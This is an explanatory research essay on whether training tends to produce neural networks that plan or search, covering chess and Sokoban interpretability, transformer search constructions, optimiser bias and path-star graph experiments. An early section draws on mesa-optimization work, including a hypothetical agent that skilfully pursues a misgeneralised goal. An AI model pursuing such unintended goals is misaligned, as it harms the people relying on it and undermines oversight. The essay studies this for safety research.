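# Why a network's ability to represent planning does not show a preference for learning it

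## Planning, search and the other ways a network can get the right answer

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by using some representation of later states or actions. A traditional chess engine plans because programmers wrote a planning routine into it. To make a neural network, engineers set up a large adjustable formula and a training procedure tunes it on examples, but nobody specifies how the finished network will pick a chess move or find a way through a maze. The network may end up planning, or it may get the right answers another way.

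Networks can carry out search, the form of planning that tries out several courses of action internally and compares where they lead. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the example of TreeQN, a network with a tree search built into its structure. Some networks that nobody designed to plan also show signs of it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) finds that a chess network relies on information about future moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) finds plans inside a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) traces how a similar network replaces a plan that runs into an obstacle with an alternative.

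The findings show that a searching network is possible and that training sometimes produces something like one. They don't show that training favours search, because they don't measure how often it produces such a network when another method would have fitted the examples just as well. The idea that training must favour search is intuitive partly because humans and hand-written programs of comparable chess strength have to do a lot of search, as Erik Jenner noted in AXRP's *38.3* (2024), a podcast interview.

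AI safety researchers care about the answer because the two kinds of system can behave differently in unfamiliar situations. A system that relies on learned habits tends to fail where those habits no longer apply, while one that searches can work out new actions to pursue whatever goal its search uses. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent (a program that takes actions) trained in mazes where every door was red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might navigate skillfully to the red objects.

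### Networks and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as an encoded chessboard, into another, such as a score for every legal move. It does this by repeated multiplication and addition, with simple non-linear steps in between. The adjustable numbers in this calculation are called weights. Jenner and colleagues studied a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that has about 109 million of them.

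Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how bad the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. The loss normally depends only on the outputs, unless engineers add a penalty for something else, such as large weights. Without such a penalty, two networks that give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs in very different ways.

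Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer divides its input into pieces (fragments of words for a language model, the 64 squares of the board for Leela) and keeps a list of numbers for each piece. It updates these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between pieces, and another operation updates each piece's list separately. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass. Leela's network has 15 layers, so a forward pass has the same number of steps for a trivial position as for a hard one.

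A recurrent network instead feeds its internal state back into itself, so the same weights can work on a problem several times. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues examined has three layers and runs them three times before each move. This matters for search, which takes many steps. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post written at the company Conjecture, treats the fixed length of a forward pass as a serious obstacle to powerful search inside a network, but Leela's network does at least some look-ahead within a single pass.

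Training also needs some standard of success. In training by imitation, every example comes with an answer to copy, and the loss measures how far the network's output is from that answer. Leela's network learned this way from a chess engine running Monte Carlo tree search, an explicit program that explores many continuations and counts how often it visits each move. Gradient descent pushed the network's move probabilities towards each move's share of the visits. The network thus learned to reproduce the results of a search, which is not the same as learning to search.

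In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives rewards instead of being given correct answers, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Model-based reinforcement learning gives the agent a model of its environment, which predicts what each action would lead to, and lets it search that model before acting. Model-free reinforcement learning leaves the model out and adjusts the agent's behaviour directly from experience. "Model-free" describes only what the engineers supplied, so something like a model may still form during training. Bush and colleagues found that the Sokoban agent formed and revised plans even though its training was model-free.

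### One maze, and what it means to search it

An agent starts in room A1 of a nine-room maze and has to reach the exit, C3, in as few moves as possible. Lines mark open doorways.

```
A3 --- B3     C3  exit
|      |      |
A2     B2 --- C2
|             |
A1 --- B1 --- C1
start
```

The lower route (right, right, up, up) takes four moves. The upper route (up, up, right, down, right, up) takes six.

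Search is computing an answer by generating candidate actions or paths, working out where they lead, and comparing them. An agent that searches from A1 follows each of the two available moves through an internal copy of the maze. It finds that one path reaches the exit in four moves and the other in six, so it takes the shorter path by moving right.

Planning by search can take a lot of computation. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, points out that K options at each of N decisions make Kᴺ possible sequences. Ten decisions with four options each give 1,048,576. Practical search programs therefore explore only the more promising branches and may miss good or bad outcomes on the others.

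An agent can also plan without searching. Suppose it holds only the lower route in memory, reads off that it will have to turn up at C1, and steps right for that reason. It used a representation of later moves, so it planned, but it did not search because it never considered the upper route. This is usually called look-ahead, which means using information about future moves to choose the present one, whether or not the agent weighs alternatives. Jenner and colleagues tested for look-ahead along a single line of play, and they list as a limitation that they did not test whether Leela's network compares several lines.

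Papers define planning differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans that influence its actions and evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences, a definition close to search. For language models, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) requires that the network's internal representation of a future word cause it to produce that word later, and to produce a context that leads up to it. Showing that a researcher can read the future word off the network's internal state is not enough.

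### Right answers without comparing futures

The agent could leave the maze by the short route without doing any of this. The crudest method is a lookup table: in A1 go right, in B1 go right, in C1 go up, in C2 go up. Filling in the table may have involved search, but the agent only reads an entry when it moves.

A big enough table can even handle new mazes. Nine rooms in a square have twelve places for a doorway, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible layouts. The player can stand in any of eight rooms in each layout, so a table with 32,768 entries would cover every maze of this size that has its exit in C3. Flawless play across a small family of puzzles therefore does not prove that a network is searching. An eight-by-eight grid has about 5 × 10³³ layouts, and no table could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

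Cached values are a subtler kind of store. The agent keeps one number per room, the length of the best route from there to the exit: 4 for A1, 3 for B1, 2 for C1, 1 for C2, and 5 for A2. In A1, it sees a 3 to the right and a 5 above, so it steps right. This could be called a search one move deep, but storing a number for each move out of each room, instead of one for each room, removes the need to look ahead at all. Reinforcement learning can learn these numbers from experience. After every step, the agent shifts the number for the room it has left a little towards one plus the number for the room it has entered, and over many runs the distances spread backwards from the exit. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, describe caching as storing the anticipated results of a search. The agent can therefore choose a good move without comparing the routes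 that might follow.

A rule of thumb can also produce right, right, up, up without any record of this maze. One such rule is "Step to an open room that is closer to the exit in a straight line, and if two are equally close, go right." Chess has many rules of this kind. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A network might learn to play it purely from how it looks on the board.

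All four methods agree, then, as long as the maze stays as it is. They come apart if the doorway between B1 and C1 closes:

| Method | Moves in the familiar maze | Moves after the doorway closes |
|---|---|---|
| Search | right, right, up, up | up, up, right, down, right, up |
| Lookup table, one entry per room | right, right, up, up | right, then into the closed doorway |
| Cached value for each room | right, right, up, up | right, left, right, left, and so on |
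| Step towards the exit | right, right, up, up | right, then no move that fits the rule |

The agent with cached values shuttles between A1 and B1 because the 3 in B1 is out of date. Daw and colleagues observe that cached values typically reflect such a change only after the agent has travelled the whole route repeatedly, whereas a search accounts for the closed doorway as soon as the agent's map includes it.

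Nobody could tell these agents apart by watching them in the familiar maze. Hubinger and colleagues point out more generally that whether a system searches depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. Bush and colleagues faced the same difficulty with an agent trained on Sokoban. It plays well, and plays better when given extra time to compute, which looks like planning. But they acknowledged that complex learned heuristics might produce the same behaviour, so they examined the network's internals.

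### What the training examples leave open

Suppose the training set holds thousands of mazes, and in every one the "step towards the exit" rule happens to find the shortest route. A network that searches and a network that applies the rule would reach the same loss, so the data alone don't determine which solution gradient descent finds.

Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to arrive at some solutions and not others when the data allow both. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, explains that a training set fixes behaviour only on the narrow range of inputs it contains, and that infinitely many functions match it there while differing elsewhere. The sources of bias it lists include the optimiser (the particular version of gradient descent), the network's architecture, and the curriculum, meaning the choice and order of training material. A learner needs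 some inductive bias, because without any it would have no basis for preferring one answer to another on an input outside its training data.

The difference matters on out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike those in training. For the maze network, these are mazes in which the shortest route first leads away from the exit. The network that applies the rule will go wrong on them. The one that searches may still find the route, but it learned its internal map and its way of tracing paths from the same limited examples, so these can also fail on unfamiliar input.

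### Mixtures

In practice, these methods are easy to combine. Daw and colleagues place search through a model and reliance on cached values at the two ends of a spectrum, and note that programs commonly search part of the way and use cached values for the rest. In the maze, an agent might trace each route for only two moves and then add the number stored there. Going right twice reaches C1, with a 2, for a total of 4; going up twice reaches A3, with a 4, for a total of 6. The agent steps right because that total is lower. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a model of human planning that works this way, called plan-until-habit. The Go program AlphaGo similarly combines search with learned estimates of which moves to explore and how good the resulting positions are.

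Trained networks also seem to contain such mixtures. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network arrive at the winning move but the final output is a different one. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was working normally in these positions, but a learned leaning towards safe play in the late layers overrode it. Pushing the network's internal activity against that leaning restored the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. An observer who saw only the look-ahead or only the final moves would therefore have been wrong about the other.

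The boundary may also be blurred in a deeper way. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests that current networks probably use heuristics that approximate parts of a search without forming a clean algorithm like Monte Carlo tree search. The post *searching for searching for search* concludes that looking for search inside networks has such serious conceptual problems that it may not be worth pursuing. That seems too strong for a maze or a chess puzzle, where a researcher can at least say what the alternatives are and check whether the network represents them. But it is a good reason not to expect one answer per network to the question "does this network search?", since the same weights may look ahead on one board and rely on a stored pattern on another. Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, choosing ones that Leela's network solves and a weaker network does not, and they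 do not claim that Leela's network looks ahead in every position.

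## Three questions: what a network can represent, can learn and tends to learn

The claim that neural networks can learn to search could mean that some choice of weights would make a network search a maze, or that gradient descent can find such weights from a random start. It could also mean that gradient descent usually finds them, even when a rule of thumb would have fitted the training mazes just as well. Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence.

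### What a network can represent

Under the strict definition in *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models* (Bhattamishra, 2026), a model can represent a function if it can produce the correct output for every input that the function covers. In symbols, if f_θ is the function a network computes with weights θ, then f is representable if there is at least one θ for which f_θ(x) = f(x) for every input x. The definition does not mention training or data, but whether a function is representable depends on the network's architecture and size. For example, a large network could hold a table of all 32,768 positions in the nine-room mazes, while a small one could not.

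Researchers usually show that a network can represent a function by choosing the weights by hand and proving that the resulting network works. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes the purpose of such constructions as demonstrating that a valid solution exists. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) provides constructions for several search algorithms. Given a record of the search so far, each transformer outputs exactly the probabilities that its algorithm would assign to each possible next step.

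Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, do the same for depth-first search. This method follows one path until it reaches the target or a dead end. From a dead end, it backs up to the last junction with an untried exit and continues from there. Their two-layer transformer receives a list of one-way links between points, along with the steps taken so far, and outputs the next step. The first layer stores the two ends of each link together. The second layer has two attention operations, called heads, that run in parallel. One head gives a high score to every point the current one links to and cancels the score of any point already visited. The other gives a lower score to the point the search came from. The network takes the highest-scoring move, so it backs up only when it can't go forward.

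Ma and Sojoudi also prove that a one-layer transformer can do this on densely linked graphs of N points only if the product of its number of heads, width and bits of precision grows at least in proportion to N². Two layers need only about N log N. Ignoring constant factors, a thousand points would require a product of a million with one layer and roughly ten thousand with two. Further layers extend look-ahead. With k layers (k ≥ 3), a suitable transformer can check before each move whether a neighbouring point leads to the target within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. A fixed number of layers therefore restricts look-ahead less than one might expect, at least in terms of what the network can represent.

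It is also clear whether a hand-built network searches or only gives the same outputs as a search, because its designers chose its steps.

### What training can find

Even if a small network can perform a task, standard training may not be able to find it, as Bhattamishra points out. A claim about learning has to name a training procedure, a source of data, a number of examples and an amount of computing time. Under those conditions, the procedure learns a function if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it ends with weights whose error is at most ε. If δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, at least 95% of training runs must produce a network that errs on at most 1% of inputs. The probability is over whatever varies from run to run, such as the starting weights and the sample of data.

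This is a looser version of a standard definition, Leslie Valiant's probably approximately correct learning. Valiant's version requires one algorithm to succeed for every function in a class and every distribution of inputs, using only a polynomial number of examples and polynomial time. The looser version is better suited to questions about gradient descent on a particular task.

According to Bhattamishra, learning can fail because there are too few examples to identify a good answer, because finding the answer would take an infeasible amount of computation even with enough examples, or because the model cannot represent any good answer. A hand-built network rules out only the last of these. A transformer may therefore be able to represent a function but not learn it. One example is parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. *Understanding the Parameter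 Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that transformers cannot learn parity for long enough inputs.

The definition measures only error, so showing that training finds search also requires tracking how the weights change. Ma and Sojoudi do this for their two-layer transformer. They prove that gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, leads it to depth-first search, and that the result extends to graphs outside the training set. In a test on 64,325 search positions from 300 random graphs, the model eventually chose a valid move in every position.

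Their conditions are demanding. Every training example paired a relabelled copy of one small graph with a written record of a depth-first search on it, including the backtracking. They fixed the first layer at its hand-built values, trained only part of the second and started that part from specially chosen weights. The starting weights matter because, if all the trainable entries begin equal, the head responsible for backtracking never switches on under one convention for handling a tie at zero.

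In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) study an agent that learns without the written records. It explores a hidden tree of branching paths and receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. They prove that a small transformer can learn depth-first search from this reward alone through policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method. The agent trains on trees one level deep, then two levels deep, and afterwards succeeds on deeper ones. This proof also restricts which weights can change.

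Both transformers search visibly, by writing out their steps or walking through the tree, so neither result shows that training would produce a search inside a single forward pass. The results do show that training can produce search under stated conditions, which a construction cannot show.

### What training tends to find

Identical architectures can end up with qualitatively different solutions in different training runs, as AISI notes: some memorise and others generalise. A tendency therefore has to be a matter of frequency across runs. Fix the architecture, the optimiser and the training data, train many networks, and set aside those that fail to fit the data. Training prefers search to a named rival if more of the remaining runs end in search than in the rival, and the rival fits the data equally well:

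P(search | fits the data) > P(rival | fits the data)

The word "prefer" describes these frequencies and doesn't imply that gradient descent wants anything.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) measured probabilities of this kind in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which works from random batches of examples.) They defined P_OPT(f|S) as the probability that an optimiser OPT has arrived at the function f, given that it has reached zero errors on a training set S. To estimate it, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often each function appeared. They counted two networks as having the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of test inputs.

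To count searching networks this way, researchers would also have to look inside the networks or include conflict cases, which are test inputs where search and its rival give different answers.

Suppose someone trains 1,000 maze networks and 900 of them solve every training maze. Of those 900, 300 search, 450 follow a rule of thumb and step towards the exit, 50 use a lookup table and 100 mix several methods. Training can produce search, since it does so in 30% of all runs. It produces search more often than the lookup table but less often than the rule of thumb. The question of whether training prefers search in general has no answer, because the result depends on the alternative. Search is behind by 600 to 300 if all the other networks are grouped as "not search", but ahead by 300 to 50 if it is compared only with lookup tables. Researchers should therefore specify which alternative they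 are comparing search with before they count.

A solution can also be preferred but hard to learn. If only 20 of the 1,000 networks had solved the training mazes, and 15 of those 20 had used search, search would be the preferred solution even though training rarely found it.

### Where the argument breaks

With these definitions, the inference from "networks can search" to "training favours search" can be written out:

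1. Some setting of the weights makes the network search.
2. A network with those weights would do well on the training task.
3. Gradient descent moves towards weights that do well on the training task.
4. Therefore gradient descent moves towards the weights that search.
5. Therefore training favours search.

The constructions for transformers support the first premise. The second is true whenever search solves the task, and the premise about gradient descent is roughly right in practice. But step 4 does not follow from them, because gradient descent moves towards some weights that do well, and the premises do not determine which. If we replaced "search" with "use a lookup table" throughout, every premise would still be true for a small enough family of mazes. The argument would then prove both that training favours search over lookup tables and that it favours lookup tables over search.

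A better version of the argument starts from a trained network that searches. This shows that gradient descent can reach weights that implement search, so networks can learn search as well as represent it. It does not show how many training runs ended in other solutions. Another version adds a premise, for example that search is the simplest solution and training favours simple solutions. That argument could work, but it would depend entirely on the added premise, which would need its own evidence.

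Knowing how many settings of a network's weights carry out search, and not just that some do, could help predict whether the network tends to learn it. Mingard and colleagues compared how often SGD reached each function with how often they would expect to get it by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. The frequencies matched closely across several architectures and datasets. This is evidence for the volume hypothesis, that training tends to find solutions that occupy a lot of the space of possible weights.

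Later evidence is more mixed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reports that networks trained with SGD generalised better than randomly sampled networks that fit the same data, but that the advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. If the volume hypothesis holds for mazes, then comparing the volume of weight settings that make a network search with the volume that make it apply a rule of thumb would be a good guide to which it tends to learn. A hand-built network is a single point in weight space, so it can't provide that comparison.

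Facts about what a network can represent support only negative conclusions about what it tends to learn. If no setting of the weights makes a network search, no training run can end in search, so training cannot prefer it. Ma and Sojoudi's limit on one-layer transformers supports such a conclusion, but only for networks that must be right on every dense graph. A smaller one-layer network might still handle the particular graphs in its training set.

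### How much one planning network should change the estimate

A trained network that plans is better evidence of a tendency to learn planning than a hand-built one, but how much better depends on how researchers found it. Suppose that 5%, 50% or 95% of the training runs that fit the data produce a planner, and that these three possibilities are equally likely at first. A researcher picks one of these runs at random and finds a planner. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by the chance of finding a planner if that possibility is true, then rescales the results to add up to one. Because the starting probabilities are equal, this means dividing 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 by their sum, 1.5, which gives new probabilities of about 3%, 33% and 63%.

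Now suppose the researcher inspects up to 100 runs, stops at the first planner and reports only that one turned up. If 5% of runs produce planners, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.994. If 50% or 95% do, the chance is 1 to many decimal places. The researcher would be almost certain to find a planner in all three cases, so the report provides almost no information about which is true.

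The number of runs inspected would have been much more useful. If the first planner was the 20th run, the 19 before it had failed to plan, which would be extremely unlikely if at least half of all runs produced planners.

| What the researcher reports | Probability that the share is 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A hand-built network plans | 33% | 33% | 33% |
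| One run picked at random is a planner | 3% | 33% | 63% |
| At least one of 100 runs is a planner | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The first planner was the 20th run inspected | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The hand-built network is not evidence about the share of trained networks that plan, because someone could have built it whatever that share was. If a person thought the share might be zero because planning was impossible for that architecture, the network shows them only that the share need not be zero. A trained network that plans, however long it took to find, shows that the share is above zero.

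Existence results therefore provide at best fairly weak evidence about the share of runs that produce planners, and sometimes none. Even the random pick, which counts heavily against a share of 5%, leaves a one-in-three chance that the share is only half. A published finding will usually fall between the random pick and the long hunt, depending on how many networks and tasks the researchers tried and whether they would have published a negative result.

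Knowing exactly what share of training runs produce planning would not establish a preference for it either, because that share has to be compared with the shares of rival solutions. Planning would be preferred at 5% if its rival appeared in 2% of runs, but not at 40% if the rival appeared in 60%. Even a 95% share may reflect training data that left no good alternative to planning.

### Reliable learning and preference

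Reliable learning can show a preference. If 99 runs in 100 end in search, training favours search in that particular set-up, provided that an equally good alternative was available.

Some tasks can be solved reliably by only one kind of search. In the task that Yang and colleagues designed, repeating a move from the same point ends the attempt, so an agent that leaves a branch half explored can never go back to it. An agent that finds the goal every time must therefore search depth-first. Reliable learning in that task doesn't show what training would produce if other strategies also worked. The reward can also determine which kind of search an agent learns. Yang and colleagues show that when some branches are more likely to hold the goal, making later rewards worth less leads the agent to try those branches first. Searching in a different order would still reach the goal, but with later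 rewards worth less, it would earn less on average.

A different optimiser might have reached a different solution, yet the objection also treats preference as a property of training in general. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have judged optimisers too much by speed and too little by the kind of solution the optimisers find. They distinguish the functions an architecture can represent from the smaller set that training can reach, and point out that the smaller set depends partly on the optimiser.

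Their example is recurrent networks, which theorists have shown to be Turing complete, meaning able in principle to carry out any computation. Some of those computations may require weights that gradient descent can't reach, because the gradient almost vanishes in the regions of weight space it would have to cross. The recurrent networks that training can reach might therefore not be Turing complete.

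Pascanu and colleagues also trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another, from identical starting weights. Networks trained with the optimiser Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks than those trained with SGD or the widely used AdamW, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. Shampoo takes into account how changing one weight affects the gradient for others. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution to method, so the case for their thesis depends more on studies that make direct comparisons.

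In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared SGD with Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives. They trained networks to tell images of the digit 0 from images of 1 and 2, and added a red patch to every 0 and a green patch to the others, so a network could succeed by using either the digit or the patch. They then swapped the colours in the test images. Networks trained with SGD scored 66.6% and those trained with Adam scored 86%, so the SGD networks had relied more on the patch. On another task, with an easy but unreliable cue and a harder, reliable one, they compared the two optimisers at a similar training loss, and Adam again led to greater use of the harder cue. Someone who had trained only with SGD might have concluded that neural networks in general tend to use the easy cue, when the result was partly due to SGD.

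Networks can learn different functions even when their errors are almost identical. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, trained pairs of networks to forecast the volatility of American shares. The networks in each pair had the same starting weights and order of data but different optimisers. In 11 of 12 comparisons, their predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those of repeated runs with a single optimiser. The two networks' errors differed in size by less than 0.7% of the typical error.

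What a network tends to learn with a given optimiser can also change with the set-up. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) gave small networks a task in which three different rules applied to different examples, one of them only 10% of the time. On the examples that followed this rare rule, networks trained with an optimiser called Muon scored 67.6%, against 55.6% for SGD with momentum, a version that carries over part of each previous step. Zhang and Liu then froze the weights attached to irrelevant background inputs, while keeping the architecture, the task and the frequency of the rare rule the same. Muon's score rose to 84.4% and SGD's to 84.9%, so Muon no longer had an advantage.

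*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a statement about an optimiser's bias is incomplete unless it specifies how the network's weights are parameterised, because the optimiser can take different paths when the same function is written in different ways.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Mingard and colleagues. When they switched between SGD, Adam and three other optimisers, the probabilities of learning particular functions changed only slightly, and they concluded that the architecture contributes most of the bias. Their tasks were standard two-way classification problems, without a planted shortcut like the coloured patch. The optimiser may matter little when one kind of solution takes up most of the space of weights, and much more when two kinds take up similar amounts. If so, the choice of optimiser would matter most in the cases where researchers want to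 know whether training tends to produce search. None of these comparisons of optimisers involved a network that could either search or use a rule of thumb, so the size of the optimiser's effect in such a network is unknown.

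## Search tasks that a network can represent but training does not solve

### What the constructions prove

In theory, little prevents a network from performing search. Universal approximation theorems guarantee that for any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, some network approximates it as closely as desired. The network may have to be larger when the permitted error is smaller, and the theorems don't provide a method for finding its weights.

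Other theorems show that transformers are Turing complete, so a transformer could in principle run any search program. These proofs assume an idealised transformer that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back for as long as the program runs, and whose numbers need more digits as the input grows. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reviews what is known about the length of this written record. If the record can grow polynomially with the size of the input, a transformer can compute anything that an ordinary computer can compute in polynomial time. With a record of only logarithmic length, it can compute far less.

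Without written steps, a transformer's number of layers limits the searches it can perform. A transformer of fixed depth can compute only functions in TC⁰, the class computable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates may take majority votes. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work showing that to decide whether two points in a graph are connected, a transformer needs a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. As in Ma and Sojoudi's construction, a few extra layers greatly increase the size of graph a transformer can search, so fixed depth rules out searches of unlimited size but not searches of graphs with a few dozen points.

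The constructions in *Transformers in the Dark* are more specific. The network reads a record of a tree search, which lists the states visited so far, an estimated value for each, and the children of each. It must choose an unvisited child to visit next. A greedy search picks the child whose parent has the highest value, and three layers are enough to do this:

1. The first layer marks each state in the record as either visited or only listed as a child.
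2. The second layer picks out the unvisited children and copies to each one the value of its parent.
3. The third layer selects the child with the highest copied value.

Algorithms that walk down from the top of the tree before every choice, including a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, need twelve layers. Longer searches need a wider network, though not more layers. For a search of T steps with B children per state, each token (one item in the record) needs 10 + TB numbers in the three-layer network and 26 + 7TB in the twelve-layer one. A 50-step search of a tree with two branches at each point would need 110 numbers per token in the three-layer network and 726 in the twelve-layer one.

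*Transformers in the Dark* proves this for a simplified transformer. Its attention picks the best match instead of taking a weighted average, and an arbitrary function replaces the usual operation that updates each token.

The same study, which first appeared at a 2025 workshop, also trained standard transformers to copy the algorithms, using 70% of a set of 20,000 records of searches through trees or small mazes. On new problems, the transformers scored about as well as the algorithms, but the scores overstated how closely the transformers had copied them. The transformers' probabilities for each next choice closely matched those of the algorithms that choose directly among unvisited states. They matched those of the algorithms that walk down the tree much less closely, partly because the training records left out the walk and the transformer had to do it all in one step.

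Every answer in this training data was a step that a search algorithm had taken, so the network could lower its loss only by behaving more like that algorithm. The experiment shows that transformers can learn to search when they are trained on search steps. It doesn't show that they would learn to search from problems and solutions alone, and training on such examples often fails.

### One hard choice

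Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task so easy that they considered any failure on it remarkable. In a path-star graph, several arms of equal length lead away from a central start node. The network receives all the links in random order, along with the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between them. (In a variant that *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also uses, the network stores the graph in its weights instead of reading it in the input.)

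Here is a small example with two arms:

```
7 → 31 → 4  → 88 → 15
7 → 62 → 50 → 9  → 23   goal
```

The network might receive the links 50→9, 7→31, 88→15, 9→23, 4→88, 7→62, 31→4, 62→50. The correct answer is 7, 62, 50, 9, 23. The numbers change from one example to the next, so memorizing that 62 was right does not help.

The only difficult part is choosing between 31 and 62. A network could search by following both arms outwards to see which ends at 23. It is easier to start at 23 and trace the links backwards through 9 and 50 to 62, because there is no choice to make at any node on the way. Tracing backwards counts as look-ahead but not as search, because it compares no alternatives. A network that solves the task may therefore not be searching, and one that fails has learned neither the search nor the easier method.

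Language models usually learn by teacher forcing. At each position in the answer, the network receives the correct answer up to that point and predicts the next token. When it predicts 50, it has already been given 7 and 62, so it only needs to find the link that begins with 62. It can predict 9 and 23 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. The cheat doesn't help the network predict 62, because two links begin with 7.

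But it does remove most of the information that could have helped the network learn to make that choice. The network could have learned to trace backwards from the later nodes, since 9 is the node before 23 and 50 is the node before 9. Once the network can follow links forwards, its loss on those nodes is close to zero and they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Only the loss on the first node remains, which is ln 2, or about 0.69, if the network gives 31 and 62 a probability of one half each.

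To reduce the loss on new graphs, the network has to get all three backward steps right. Getting only two right still leads to the wrong node, so it doesn't reduce the loss. If the network had ten candidate operations for each step, only one of the 1,000 combinations would work, and the loss would be nearly the same for the other 999. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that under certain assumptions the time needed to learn from such a signal grows exponentially with the number of steps.

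They trained a small GPT-style transformer from scratch, a recurrent network called Mamba, also from scratch, and GPT-2 Large, which had already learned from ordinary text. Each had 200,000 examples of graphs of one shape. On new graphs of that same shape, all three did about as well as picking an arm at random, or worse. The results for GPT-2 Large, in per cent, were:

| Arms | Nodes on the path, with the start | Chance | Standard training | Earlier answers hidden | Answer reversed |
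|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

To check that the networks were using the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as the first step. On every shape except the one with 20 arms, the networks followed that neighbour's arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

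The column for hidden answers comes from the experiment in which Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the shortcut. They replaced the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless placeholder, so the network had no previous node to follow a link from. GPT-2 Large then solved most of the shapes, including the first choice it had previously failed to learn. This supports their diagnosis, but mostly for one pretrained network. The small transformer solved only the easiest shape and Mamba solved none, usually because they could no longer fit even the training data.

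Reversing the answer turned the task into a series of single backward links, and GPT-2 Large learned it almost perfectly. The architecture could therefore learn each step of the easy method when the examples showed it one step at a time. In another test, the network had to predict only the first node, which removed the cheat because there were no later nodes to predict. GPT-2 Large still scored at chance. The cheat apparently causes failure by leaving the network with only the first node to learn from, which is too hard to learn alone, and not by leading it to a bad solution that it would otherwise have avoided.

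### Changing the supervision

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that the failure Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed on teacher forcing came at least partly from how they had set up the task. Frydenlund used small decoder-only transformers, in which each token receives information only from the tokens before it, as in most language models. Frydenlund had earlier proved that such networks can represent a solution with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the path's length. On the standard task, the networks failed even on graphs of nine nodes, despite training on 100 million freshly generated examples.

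Several changes made small graphs learnable, including hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes in the answer and training the network to rank all the nodes still to come instead of predicting only the next one. Training on graphs with branching arms also worked, even though the test graphs had plain arms.

The most informative change left the cheat available. The target in the question became a random node on the correct arm, instead of always being the node at its end. In the example above, the target might be 50 instead of 23, and the network would have to trace back only one link to find 62. Once it had learned to trace one link, it could learn to trace two, and then three. Frydenlund argues that all the successful changes work by breaking the problem into smaller versions of itself. The cheat is then only part of the explanation, because a network can learn the task with the cheat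 still available.

Frydenlund also questions whether the task has much to do with planning. In one experiment, the networks first had to list the two ends of every arm. They could often name the first node of an arm but not the last, although finding it only required following links, without any choices. Only 4 of 80 runs went on to solve the task. The hard part seems to be chaining the links, and choosing among arms is easy once a network can do that.

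None of these remedies scaled to larger graphs. The random-node method succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs when Frydenlund returned to a set-up close to the original, with a fixed dataset and the question placed after the graph.

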